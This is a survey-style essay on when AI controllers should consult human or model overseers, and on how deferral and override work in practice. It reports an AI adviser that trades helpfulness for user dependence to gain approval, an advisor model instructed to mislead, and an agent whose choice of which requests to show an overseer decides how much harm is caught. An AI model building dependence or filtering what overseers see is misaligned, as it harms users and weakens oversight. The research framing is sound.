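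The alternative is to give the overseer the missing fact. The BFU also recommended this, asking ICAO to develop an automatic link that would send advisories to the ground. With such a link, the officer would not unknowingly contradict an advisory. At Überlingen, however, he began his instruction seven seconds before the advisory existed, so the link could only have helped him correct the instruction, and it would have had to work very fast.

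### People with the last word over an algorithm

The officer at Überlingen never saw the machine's output. In most studies of people working with algorithms, the person sees the algorithm's output, often has additional information, and makes the final decision. The argument for free information implies that the person and algorithm together should do at least as well as the algorithm alone if the person weighs both sources correctly.

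It's harder to improve an algorithm by overruling it than it sounds. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right, and a person reverses 20 of them. If $r$ is the share of those 20 that the algorithm had right, the number of correct decisions changes by

$$20(1-2r).$$

A person who picks the 20 at random has an $r$ of 80% and lowers the total from 80 to 68. To break even, she has to pick cases where the algorithm is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. If she acts on information that is relevant but too weak to identify such cases, she makes the decisions worse.

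Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, they developed quasi-experimental methods to evaluate the overrides. They found that most judges' overrides were no better than random, and that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so the combination of judge and algorithm was worse than the algorithm alone for those judges.

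In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists diagnose patients with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information that the AI didn't use. The contextual information improved the diagnoses. The AI's predictions didn't reliably do so, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is generally best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

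Treating overlapping evidence as independent can cancel out a useful fact. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a disease affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. The radiologist also knows that the patient once had surgery in that spot, which could explain the shadow. That divides the odds by 4, so the correct probability is 10% again. The AI has seen the same shadow but doesn't know about the surgery, and it reports that the shadow multiplies the odds by 4. If the radiologist treats this report as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, and her odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31% instead of the correct 10%.

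Always trusting the AI less would reduce this error, but she would then make too little use of its prediction when it had information she had missed.

### Over a hundred experiments, and then four hundred papers

These two studies cover two professions, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies from many fields in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, combinations of humans and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' $g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

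*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the results, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Hardly any of the studies had appeared in the same researchers' earlier analysis, but the pattern was the same.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
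| The better of humans or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better party's scores. The first row shows why organizations can be pleased with an arrangement that isn't the best available. If people score 60 alone, the AI 80, and the two together 72, anyone who compares the combination only with the people will report a gain of 12 points. Most of the experiments in the 2026 analysis don't allow a comparison with the AI alone, because only 171 of the 1,955 results include its score.

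"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, and partly an artificial one, because researchers identify the better party from the results, and whichever comes out ahead has probably had some luck. If the two are equal and each average rests on 50 independent scores, luck alone makes the winner look about 0.08 standard deviations too good, which is too little to explain the gap of −0.35. Removing eight outlying experiments out of 54 reduces the gap more, to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

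Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. The 2026 figures depend on AI agents having read the papers correctly. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI from a different developer agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The disagreements came from papers whose full text the second AI couldn't open.

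Neither average shows that combinations do worse than the machine alone, because the human was the better party in some experiments. The 2024 analysis separated these cases. It found that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans, but outperformed both when the humans were better.

### When the last word helped

That gain is the main evidence in favour of human control. It makes sense because a person who is better at the task than the AI is probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong, and she has less to lose from trusting herself too much. On this account, a human veto is most valuable over a weak system and becomes harmful as the system improves.

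The 2026 analysis only partly supports this. Combinations beat humans alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the humans were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore don't clearly reproduce the earlier gain with generative AI. This may be because a fluent answer is harder to reject than a bare score, but the analysis doesn't test that explanation.

Human-AI combinations did better in experiments where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task than in experiments that combined their judgments. They improved more on humans alone and compared better with the stronger of the two. Improvements over humans alone were also larger when the AI explained its answers. Both findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.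 The radiology study favours a different kind of division, in which the human handles some cases and the machine handles others.

The remaining 10% of bail judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. So useful information was available in the courtroom, but the typical judge did not use it well when overriding the algorithm.

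Removing the override would improve the decisions of nine judges in ten but lose the contribution of the tenth. A designer could compromise by keeping it only for people whose record shows that their overrides help, but in bail that record is incomplete because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing.

### From overriding to asking

A controller that asks an overseer and always obeys is much like an algorithm that a person can overrule. In both cases the person's judgment becomes the decision, including any mistakes she makes in weighing the evidence. The findings about overrides therefore apply most directly to this kind of controller.

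These findings apply less well to a controller that chooses when to ask. The judges decided when to step in, and most of them chose badly. A controller that asks makes that choice itself, and it may have some information about where its answers are weak. If so, handing over those cases can improve performance even when the human is less accurate on average, as in the earlier example of common and rare states. Methods called learning to defer train a system to make this choice. The meta-analyses can't rule out gains from handing over selected cases, because most of the experiments they average weren't designed to test for them.

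Choosing when to ask also doesn't help in cases like Überlingen, where the controller has the decisive fact and isn't uncertain, but may defer to an overseer who lacks that fact. A rule to ask only when unsure would rightly keep the controller from asking, but it wouldn't protect against an overseer who steps in uninvited, as the Zurich officer did.

A controller can include its fact when it asks a question, as when the car reports that its tires are slipping and asks whether to change lanes. This would be useful even if the overseer sometimes ignored the report, but the benefit may be limited, since the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and still weighed it wrongly. A controller therefore needs to determine both whether the overseer has received the fact and whether it changes her answers.

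An oracle that is itself a program may avoid some human errors, such as those caused by tiredness on a night shift or the memory of last week's shocking case. But machines can also count the same evidence twice. If a controller and a stronger model learned from similar data, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A controller that treats the stronger model's answer as a fully independent opinion would repeat the radiologists' error with the roles reversed.

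## Asking too often during long tasks

A controller that asks one question and acts on the answer soon finds out whether the advice was good. In a longer task, such as a language model repairing software over dozens of steps, each piece of advice changes the situation in which the controller takes its next step, and it may have to take that step without help. Asking can therefore go wrong in two more ways. The advice may suit someone more capable than the controller, and constant questions may wear down or change either the controller or the overseer.

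### Who has to finish the job

Write $Q^E(s,a)$ for the expected score if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then handles every later step. Write $Q^C(s,a)$ for the expected score if the controller handles the later steps alone. An expert that judges actions by its own prospects recommends the first of these two actions, but a controller that has to finish alone needs the second:

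$$\arg\max_a Q^E(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_a Q^C(s,a).$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program has a bug. Rewriting the faulty module takes five more steps. A patch takes two, but even a perfect patch fixes the bug only 85% of the time. The expert gets each step right 99% of the time and the controller 80%, and one wrong step ruins the repair. If the expert carries out the repair, the rewrite succeeds $0.99^5 = 95\%$ of the time and the patch $0.85 \times 0.99^2 = 83\%$, so the expert recommends the rewrite. If the controller carries it out, the rewrite succeeds 33% of the time and the patch 54%.

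Now suppose the controller can ask for help with some of the remaining steps, and that help raises its accuracy on a step to 99%.

| Later steps with help | Rewrite succeeds (%) | Patch succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 54 |
| 1 | 41 | 67 |
| 2 | 50 | 83 |
| 3 | 62 | 83 |
| 4 | 77 | 83 |
| 5 | 95 | 83 |

The expert's recommendation is right only if the controller gets help with all five steps. If it gets help with two or fewer, a controller that follows the recommendation does worse than one that never asked and chose the patch. So a controller with a limited number of questions can do worse by using its first question to get a plan it has too few questions left to finish.

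The expert in this example has all the facts about the bug, and it isn't short-sighted like the one in Avraham and Mirsky's Strategy automaton. It is wrong about who will do the work. Even their teacher oracle rates an action by the highest total return still possible after it, which assumes the best play from then on. That assumption was safe in Strategy because the controller could keep asking.

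An expert could avoid the mistake if it knew how capable the controller was. *ExecTune* analyses systems in which a guide model writes a strategy for a second model to carry out, and finds that performance depends on how likely the second model is to follow the strategy faithfully. The guide therefore needs to know the second model's abilities as well as the task.

### A learned rule for silence and consultation

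Sowietzki and colleagues built ARIA to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one. The cheap model, or executor, is a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort. The advisor, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, reads the task and the full history, then gives an assessment and recommends next steps.

The workflow pauses before each new instruction to the executor, whenever progress stalls, and just before the executor delivers its work. At each pause, ARIA uses three facts to decide whether to consult.

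| What ARIA takes into account | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position in the task | first stop; second or third; later; just before delivery |
| Latest result | nothing run yet; no visible error; visible error |
| Earlier advice in this task | none; some |

This gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ states. Sowietzki and colleagues left out the executor's confidence because earlier research had found that language models are poor at locating their own mistakes. The state is crude, though, because a program can run without any visible error and still solve the wrong problem.

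ARIA learns from a score that rewards success and charges for advice:

$$G = Y - \lambda\,\frac{\bar c}{\Delta}\,N_c.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the executor solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, $N_c$ is the number of consultations, $\bar c$ is the average price of one consultation, and $\Delta$ is the average spend per task when the executor consults at every stop. The designer sets $\lambda$, the weight given to spending relative to solving a task. On the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the main setting of $\lambda = 0.10$ gives each consultation a penalty of about 0.03, so the advice has to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points to offset it.

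For every state, ARIA keeps the average score that followed staying silent and the average that followed consulting, counting against each choice only the consultations from that point on. In training it chooses at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, so that both averages have data. In the test it picks the option with the higher average and stays silent if they tie. The executor finishes every training attempt itself, so these averages measure how useful advice is to the executor, which the expert in the made-up repair misjudged.

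Sowietzki and colleagues trained ARIA three times for each benchmark, using about 150 attempts at some 50 tasks for SWE-bench. They tested it on 50 other SWE-bench tasks, 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers work such as data analysis and system administration, and 40 telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Only the last arrangement allowed the advisor to do the work. The others allowed at most four consultations per task.

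| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Advice once, at the start | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| Coordinating model decides | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Advice at every stop | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| Advice at start, end and stalls | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| ARIA | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
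| Advisor does the work alone | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

Always consulting beat never consulting by 14 to 16 points on all three benchmarks, so these results give no evidence that the executor would have done better without an advisor. The milder problem, that always consulting does worse than ARIA, is clear only on SWE-bench, where ARIA solved 14 points more at about the same cost ($22.09 for the 50 tasks, against $21.39). The two were level on Terminal-Bench, although ARIA cost 11% less. ARIA's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

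The advisor working alone succeeded more often than any setup that used it only for advice, so it was the best choice if only success mattered. But it cost $45.90 on SWE-bench, about twice as much as ARIA.

### Running out of questions

On SWE-bench, ARIA made 53.5% of its consultations just before delivery. That timing fits the executor's failures, because 86% of them when it worked alone were failures to check the work properly, which a last review can catch. If the advisor finds the work off track, the executor gets one more round of revision.

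Because ARIA sometimes chose at random in training, Sowietzki and colleagues could compare attempts with and without advice in the same state. When the executor was about to deliver, had no visible error and had received no earlier advice, consulting raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 15 to 85.

In a longer task, a controller that consults at every stop has used up its four questions before this final review, which probably explains much of its poor score. Raising the limit to ten questions brought its success rate to 54.7%, which supports this explanation. The total cost with the higher limit was about $28.

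On the customer-service tasks, by contrast, ARIA made 82% of its consultations in the middle of the task. Success with constant advice fell from 87.5% when its limit was raised from four to ten, and the cost rose by $5.04, or 56%. Sowietzki and colleagues report that constant advice then recovered a smaller share of the gap between the executor and the advisor than its share of the extra cost. Given the cost, that implies a success rate below about 86%. A fall of 2 points could easily be chance, since constant advice with a limit of four varied by 2.5 points between runs. These figures also don't show that constant advice did worse than the executor alone, which had a success rate of 72.5%.

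A single consultation at the start, again in customer service, scored 70.0% and was the only advised arrangement to score below the executor alone. This would fit with the advisor proposing plans that the executor couldn't finish alone, as in the example of the rewrite. But both scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the same arrangement seemed to help on the other two benchmarks.

Judging advice by its effect on the next step would have given the wrong answer in some of these tasks. Late in a SWE-bench task, after earlier advice and with an error showing, consulting made the next step 35 percentage points less likely to run without an error, but it raised the estimated chance of solving the task by 23 points (95% interval −3 to 46). Sowietzki and colleagues think the advice caused extra work before any benefit appeared. Strategy was an extreme case, because the teacher's best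 advice there was to fail first.

A controller can also ask too seldom. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated ARIA's averages with a higher penalty for seeking advice, using the same training attempts. At $\lambda = 0.35$ ARIA consulted the advisor 2.0 times per task instead of 2.8 and solved 34.0% of tasks, and at $\lambda = 0.50$ it consulted 1.6 times and solved 29.3%. The coordinating model, the language model that already assigned work to the executor, asked even less when it could decide for itself. It consulted the advisor about once every 2.5 SWE-bench tasks, with 77% of requests in the last third of the task. The models in the study by You and colleagues instead consulted an expert even when doing so was certain to lose them points, so a designer can't assume that a language model will always ask too often or always ask too seldom.

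### Advice that the executor ignored

Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench. The share was 16% when advice came at random moments, 47% under the rule of asking at the start, the end and stalls, and 71% when the executor got advice at every stop, with a limit of ten. Total failures shrank, so these shares would have risen somewhat even if the executor had ignored advice no more often. But the number of failures caused mainly by ignored advice also rose, from roughly 16 with random timing to roughly 45 with ARIA.

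The executor ignored advice most often just before delivery, in 36% to 40% of cases. In customer service the rate stayed below 7% throughout. The advisor model also served as the automatic judge that sorted the failures into types. People who checked 40 of the failures agreed with the judge on 35, but on only 7 of the 10 from ARIA.

This limits what the SWE-bench results can show about over-reliance. Bad advice would do less harm to an executor that disregards more than a third of its final reviews than to an obedient controller. A better rule for when to ask can't solve the problem, because ARIA asked for advice when it was most useful and the executor often didn't use it.

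### Correct advice at every step

In a different experiment, models received advice without choosing to ask for it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the best genuine offer from online listings, and choosing which of four code changes to accept. Another model, GPT-5, sent a suggestion with every decision. GPT-5 had the right answer each time and was instructed either to help or to mislead, but the acting model wasn't told which.

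Helpful advice raised success by an average of 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%. Qwen3.8-27B gained 28.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.3. On the online listing tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with advice than without it, but there were only ten of these tasks, so the difference may be noise.

If the fall was real, obedience can't explain it, because a model that always followed this advisor's recommendations should have been right nearly every time. The model must have rejected or misread some correct suggestions, or made mistakes while weighing them against its own judgment. More advice can therefore hurt a controller that doesn't always follow it, even when the advice is correct.

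Misleading advice had a much larger effect, lowering success by 40.6 points on average. The same Claude model lost 75 points on the website task. So the models weren't generally hard to persuade, and something else must explain why the executor tended to ignore its advisor on SWE-bench. The kind of advice may matter, because an executor that accepts a criticism of its finished code has to start work again, while choosing a different listing takes no more work than choosing the first one.

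Robinson and colleagues also tested a filter that estimates how much to trust the advisor. It recovered most of the loss from misleading advice, but when the advice was helpful, it lost 17.2 points, almost the whole gain from that advice.

### What constant advice does to a learner

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have long treated advice as a limited resource. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor gave one agent a fixed budget for advising another. Sowietzki and colleagues cite this work for the finding that the value of a fixed budget can depend on when the advisor uses it. In Torrey and Taylor's setup, advice is meant to help the learner master the task sooner and then manage alone, whereas ARIA's executor never learns and needs the advisor for as long as it works.

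Advice can speed up learning by leading a learner to rewards it would rarely find by chance. But constant advice can also slow learning, because a learner that always follows the expert sees only the results of the expert's choices. In the software bug example, a controller that rewrites the module every time, with help at every step, never finds out that it does better with the patch when working alone. Strategy showed a related failure, in which constant correct advice during training left the controller no better when it had nobody to ask.

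The same problem affects learning when to ask. A controller can't learn how much advice helps unless it sometimes acts without it. ARIA's training left at least a 5% chance of taking whichever option currently looked worse, so it kept collecting evidence about not asking even in states where asking looked better. A controller that always asks collects no such evidence, so it couldn't detect that it no longer needed its advisor.

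### The person who has to answer

ARIA's advisor doesn't get tired, and the training score applies a fixed penalty for each consultation, but a person can lose patience. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that feeds people who can't easily feed themselves. Picking up food is hard for a robot because foods differ so much, and the person being fed can often tell it which way to use the fork. But that person may be watching television or talking to someone, and may not want to supervise every bite.

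The researchers measured the burden with an online study in which people answered a robot's questions every minute or two, sometimes while doing another task. The 106 participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists imitating such limitations, and 89 people without them. After each question, participants rated how demanding it was. The researchers used these ratings to build a model that predicts a person's workload from the recent history of questions.

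Their selective controller compares this prediction with its uncertainty about how to pick up the food. Let $G$ be an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one. A large $G$ means that the robot's favorite could easily be the wrong choice. The robot asks if

$$G > w \times \text{predicted workload},$$

where $w$ is a constant that the designer tunes. Its reluctance to ask therefore grows with the burden that it has already imposed.

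In simulation, each controller's combined score was 0.4 times its success minus 0.6 times the change in workload. The controller that always asked had by far the highest success, 0.64, compared with 0.35 for the one that never asked. The combined score depended on whose ratings the workload model was trained on.

| Ratings used in the workload model | Never ask | Always ask | Ask selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
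| People without limitations | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| People with limitations, and therapists | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Both groups | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Always asking scored far below never asking with the second group's ratings, although it fed people much more successfully. This result depends mostly on the scoring rule. The simulated workload starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by the scores, it falls to zero if the robot never asks and rises to 0.66 if it always asks. The low workload therefore accounts for 0.30 of the 0.44 points that never asking received. If success counted for more than about 70% of the score, always asking would score higher than never asking.

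The workload model may also be unreliable. Participants with limitations and the therapists rated their workload at 0.40 on average, and the others rated theirs at 0.36, a small but statistically significant difference. In the simulation, however, constant asking gives the first group a workload of 0.66 and the second 0.16, which suggests that the fitted model exaggerates the difference. For the first group, the selective controller asked about only 8% of foods and did no better than never asking on either success or the combined score, although Banerjee and colleagues write that it beat never asking in all three settings.

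A test with a real robot gave clearer support for selective asking. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, had the robot pick up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective controller mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and hard to pick up, and handled the other two alone. Its success was 26% higher than with the controller that never asked, and the change in people's workload was 47% smaller than with constant asking. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported little workload under any method. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this participant was used to asking others for help. This is only one person, but the result is a reason not to assume that disabled users will always find questions more burdensome.

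### Approving by habit

The simulated person in the feeding study always names the best action, no matter how many questions the robot has already asked. A real person's answers may get worse as the robot asks more questions, which would be another drawback of constant asking.

This matters most when a controller asks for permission. In a made-up example, a software agent makes 100 requests a day, two of which would do damage. Its overseer can veto any of them, but she has time to read only 20 carefully and approves the rest by habit. If she picks the 20 at random, she stops an average of 0.4 damaging actions a day.

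If the agent could instead send her 25 requests that included both damaging ones, she would stop 1.6 a day, four times as many as when it asks about everything. The gain depends on which requests the agent leaves out. If it drops damaging requests more than three quarters of the time, she stops fewer than when it asks about everything. An agent that can't recognize its own dangerous actions is therefore a poor judge of which requests to leave out.

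The damage would also be hard to detect from the agent's records, which would show 100 requests and 100 answers whether or not the overseer read the requests. A high approval rate could mean that the agent behaves well or that the overseer approves requests without reading them.

### Reliance that grows with use

Habits of this kind take time to form. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of the process. The adviser in the model is an AI and the advisee is a human, so the roles are the reverse of those in a controller that asks a person. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice at round $t$. It changes according to

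$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds dependence and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. If $\eta = 0.01$ and nothing fades, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 such messages. Oberman compares this to someone who uses an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route.

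The adviser's reward in the model is the person's approval. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent on it. The less helpful answer gets less approval now, but a person who relies on the adviser rates its later answers more highly. Whether this raises the adviser's total approval depends on how long the relationship lasts.

In Oberman's numerical example, a dependence-building message costs 0.1 of approval and raises reliance by 0.01 at first, which adds 0.01 of approval in each later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the first such message earns back

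$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097,$$

which is just short of its cost. A sixteenth round brings the total to 0.102. An adviser that maximizes approval therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions and does so in 16-round sessions, with no change in its goals or abilities. If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the same adviser builds dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows it 47% of the time, and gives the most helpful answers after that.

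A safety check at the start would miss this, because reliance is then zero and no single message does much harm. Oberman proves that capping the adviser's influence at a level the conversation can't change limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Resetting reliance to zero often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build it. Both measures sacrifice some useful help, and neither undoes past harm or protects the person's own skills, which may fade from disuse even if the adviser isn't trying to encourage dependence.

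The model contains no data about real people, and it assumes that the person either obeys a message or ignores it. But people can also use advice as evidence. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

Most of the controllers described so far can't develop reliance in this way during use. ARIA's 24 pairs of averages stay fixed after training, so it doesn't become more likely to consult as it completes more tasks. A controller that keeps learning during use could come to rely more on its adviser, especially if its score rewarded agreement with the adviser rather than success at the task.

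## Learning when to ask and when to set the answer aside

ARIA compares consulting with staying silent in only 24 coarse states. Methods for learning to defer try to make this comparison for every input.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that such a system should follow. Let $x$ be what the controller observes, $y$ the correct answer, $m$ the expert's answer and $c(x)$ the cost of asking. The controller should hand over the decision when

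$$P(m = y \mid x) - c(x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x).$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being correct on inputs that look like this one, minus the penalty for asking. The right side is the chance that the controller's best answer is correct. The rule from You and colleagues was similar but used the expert's average accuracy.

The expert may see more than $x$, but the controller has to choose using $x$ alone. A car with no access to its remote supervisor's camera feed can still learn that she is usually right about merging traffic in the rain.

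### Why "ask when unsure" is a different rule

An older approach, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to 1970, assigns the same penalty $c$ to every refusal to answer. The system answers only if its confidence is at least $1-c$. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, it asks the expert whenever its confidence is below 80%. This rule doesn't account for the expert's ability. That does no harm if the expert is equally good at everything, but if the expert has strong and weak subjects, the two rules can give very different results.

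The made-up numbers below describe four equally common kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Controller's confidence (%) | Controller right (%) | Expert right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95 | 95 | 85 |
| Hard for the controller only | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Hard for both | 55 | 55 | 40 |
| Confident errors | 95 | 30 | 90 |

Never asking gives the right answer 60% of the time, always asking 76%, and asking only when confidence is below 80% 64%. The confidence rule does worse here than always asking because it sends the expert the inputs that are hard for both, where the expert is the less accurate of the two, and leaves out the confident errors, where help would do the most good.

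Comparing the controller's confidence with the expert's accuracy solves only one of these problems. The controller now keeps the inputs that are hard for both, and its score rises to 67.5%. But it still assigns 95% confidence to its confident errors, so it keeps those too. A controller that used its true accuracy would score 82.5%, but learning that accuracy requires a record of cases where its confident answers were wrong.

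It may not be able to tell the confident errors from the routine inputs. In that case, it should hand both kinds to the expert, because its true accuracy on the two together is 62.5% and the expert's is 87.5%. It would still score 80%.

The entropy and utility rules that Avraham and Mirsky tested are versions of "ask when unsure".

### Training the answer and the handover together

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output to an ordinary classifier, which already has an output for each possible answer. The new output means "defer". The network turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 and chooses the largest. Each training example contains an input, the correct answer and the expert's answer, and the training loss is

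$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The loss always penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a low probability. When the expert was right, so that $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ equals 1, it also penalizes the network for giving "defer" a low probability. When the expert was wrong, nothing in the loss rewards deferring.

A network that minimizes this loss perfectly outputs $P(y=k\mid x)$ for answer $k$ and $P(m=y\mid x)$ for "defer", each divided by $1+P(m=y\mid x)$. Because the divisor is the same, the largest output matches the choice the deferral rule would make when asking carries no penalty. Suppose there are two possible answers, with chances of 60% and 40%, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The outputs for the two answers and "defer" are then 32%, 21% and 47%, so the network defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the outputs are 40%, 27%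 and 33%, and the network gives the first answer.

A simpler method would train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the data contain a majority group that the expert classifies perfectly and a minority group that a simple classifier could handle. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fits neither well. Training the classifier and the handover rule together allows the classifier to fit the minority group while the expert handles the majority.

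This division of work is efficient while the expert is available. But it gives the controller no incentive to learn what the expert does well, so the pair may perform badly if the expert becomes unavailable. A designer who expects such interruptions may prefer a controller that performs slightly worse with the expert but much better alone.

### Using an answer without obeying it

In standard learning to defer, the expert's answer becomes the decision. That wastes answers that are wrong in a predictable way, such as those of the reversed tipster, whose forecasts were valuable to anyone who bet against them.

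Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, separate asking for an answer from adopting it. They give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average and its error has a variance of 0.25. Its average squared error is then 9.25. Suppose also that the controller's own forecast has an average squared error of 4, and that asking adds a penalty of 1 in the same units. A controller that must use the answer unchanged shouldn't ask, because its total would be 10.25. A controller that subtracts 3 degrees from the answer has a total of 1.25, so it should ask every time.

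In each round of their set-up, the controller has its own prediction $h$ and sees which experts are available and what they charge. It can use $h$ for free. Otherwise it picks one expert and, before seeing the answer $m$, commits to a correction function $\Delta$. Its final prediction is

$$\hat y = m + \Delta(m-h).$$

If $\Delta$ is always zero, the controller obeys. If $\Delta(m-h)$ equals $-(m-h)$, the final prediction is $h$, so the controller has set the answer aside. Half of that correction gives the midpoint between the two predictions. Montreuil and colleagues limit the size of corrections, which can rule out setting an answer aside completely. They use cubic polynomials for $\Delta$, so a controller can accept an answer almost unchanged when the disagreement is small and discount it when the disagreement is large.

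The controller learns the corrections while it is also learning which answers are worth buying, so it can stop buying too early. Suppose that after a few purchases it has learned to subtract only 1 of the 3 degrees. Its squared error with the weather model is then 4.25, and the fee brings the total to 5.25, which is still worse than working alone. If it stops buying now, it gets no more answers from which to learn the rest of the correction, and it will wrongly conclude that the weather model isn't worth the fee.

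Response-Aware UCB, the method that Montreuil and colleagues propose, allows for this. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, a family of rules that favor options which might turn out to be good. The controller gives each expert the score

$$\text{own expected loss} - \text{expert's expected loss after correction} - \text{fee} + \text{bonus},$$

and it asks the expert with the highest score if that score is positive. The bonus is larger when the controller knows less about how well an expert could do. It has to cover ordinary noise and also the extra loss from corrections that the controller hasn't finished learning.

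Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total extra cost over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$. The extra cost is measured against a policy that is given all the relevant probabilities in advance but must also choose the expert and the correction before the answer is revealed. The bound on the average extra cost per round is about a fifth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

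The proof assumes that each expert's best correction follows a fixed pattern and that the expected losses are linear in features the controller can observe. It also assumes that asking for an answer doesn't affect the outcome, and that the controller observes the outcome every time. Weather forecasting meets the last two conditions. But a car that asks its driver a question may change what she does next, and the car often won't learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

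The experiments used a synthetic data stream and temperature records from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. Seven other methods chose when to ask but used every answer unchanged.

| Average cost, including fees | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.081 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 2.59 |
| Best of the seven others | 0.083 | 4.61 | 4.02 | 2.64 |

The new method's cost was 2% to 7% lower than its best rival's. For Jena and Delhi, it requested an answer in every scored round, so its advantage there must have come from correcting the answers or choosing better among the experts, rather than from deciding when not to ask. When Montreuil and colleagues added the same ability to make corrections to two simpler rules for requesting answers, one of the rules matched the new method on three of the four streams, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the corrections.

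When the fee for Jena rose to 50 times its starting level, the method asked for answers in 0.1% of rounds, down from 96%. It had the lowest cost at all six fees tested, but its lead was only 0.2% at the highest fee because asking is rarely worthwhile at that level.

### Estimating how far to trust an expert

All these rules need an estimate of the expert's reliability. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that works beside an expert. The learner repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It starts with a list of possible worlds, each with different payoffs, and a probability for each world. The expert knows which world is the true one. The learner sees the expert's payoffs but not which actions the expert chose.

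Even a perfect expert may teach such a learner nothing. Suppose one of two machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The expert always plays the better machine, so it wins 70% of the time whichever machine that is, and the learner can't tell from the expert's winnings which one is better. If the learner plays the left machine once and wins, however, its probability that the left one is better rises from 50% to 70%.

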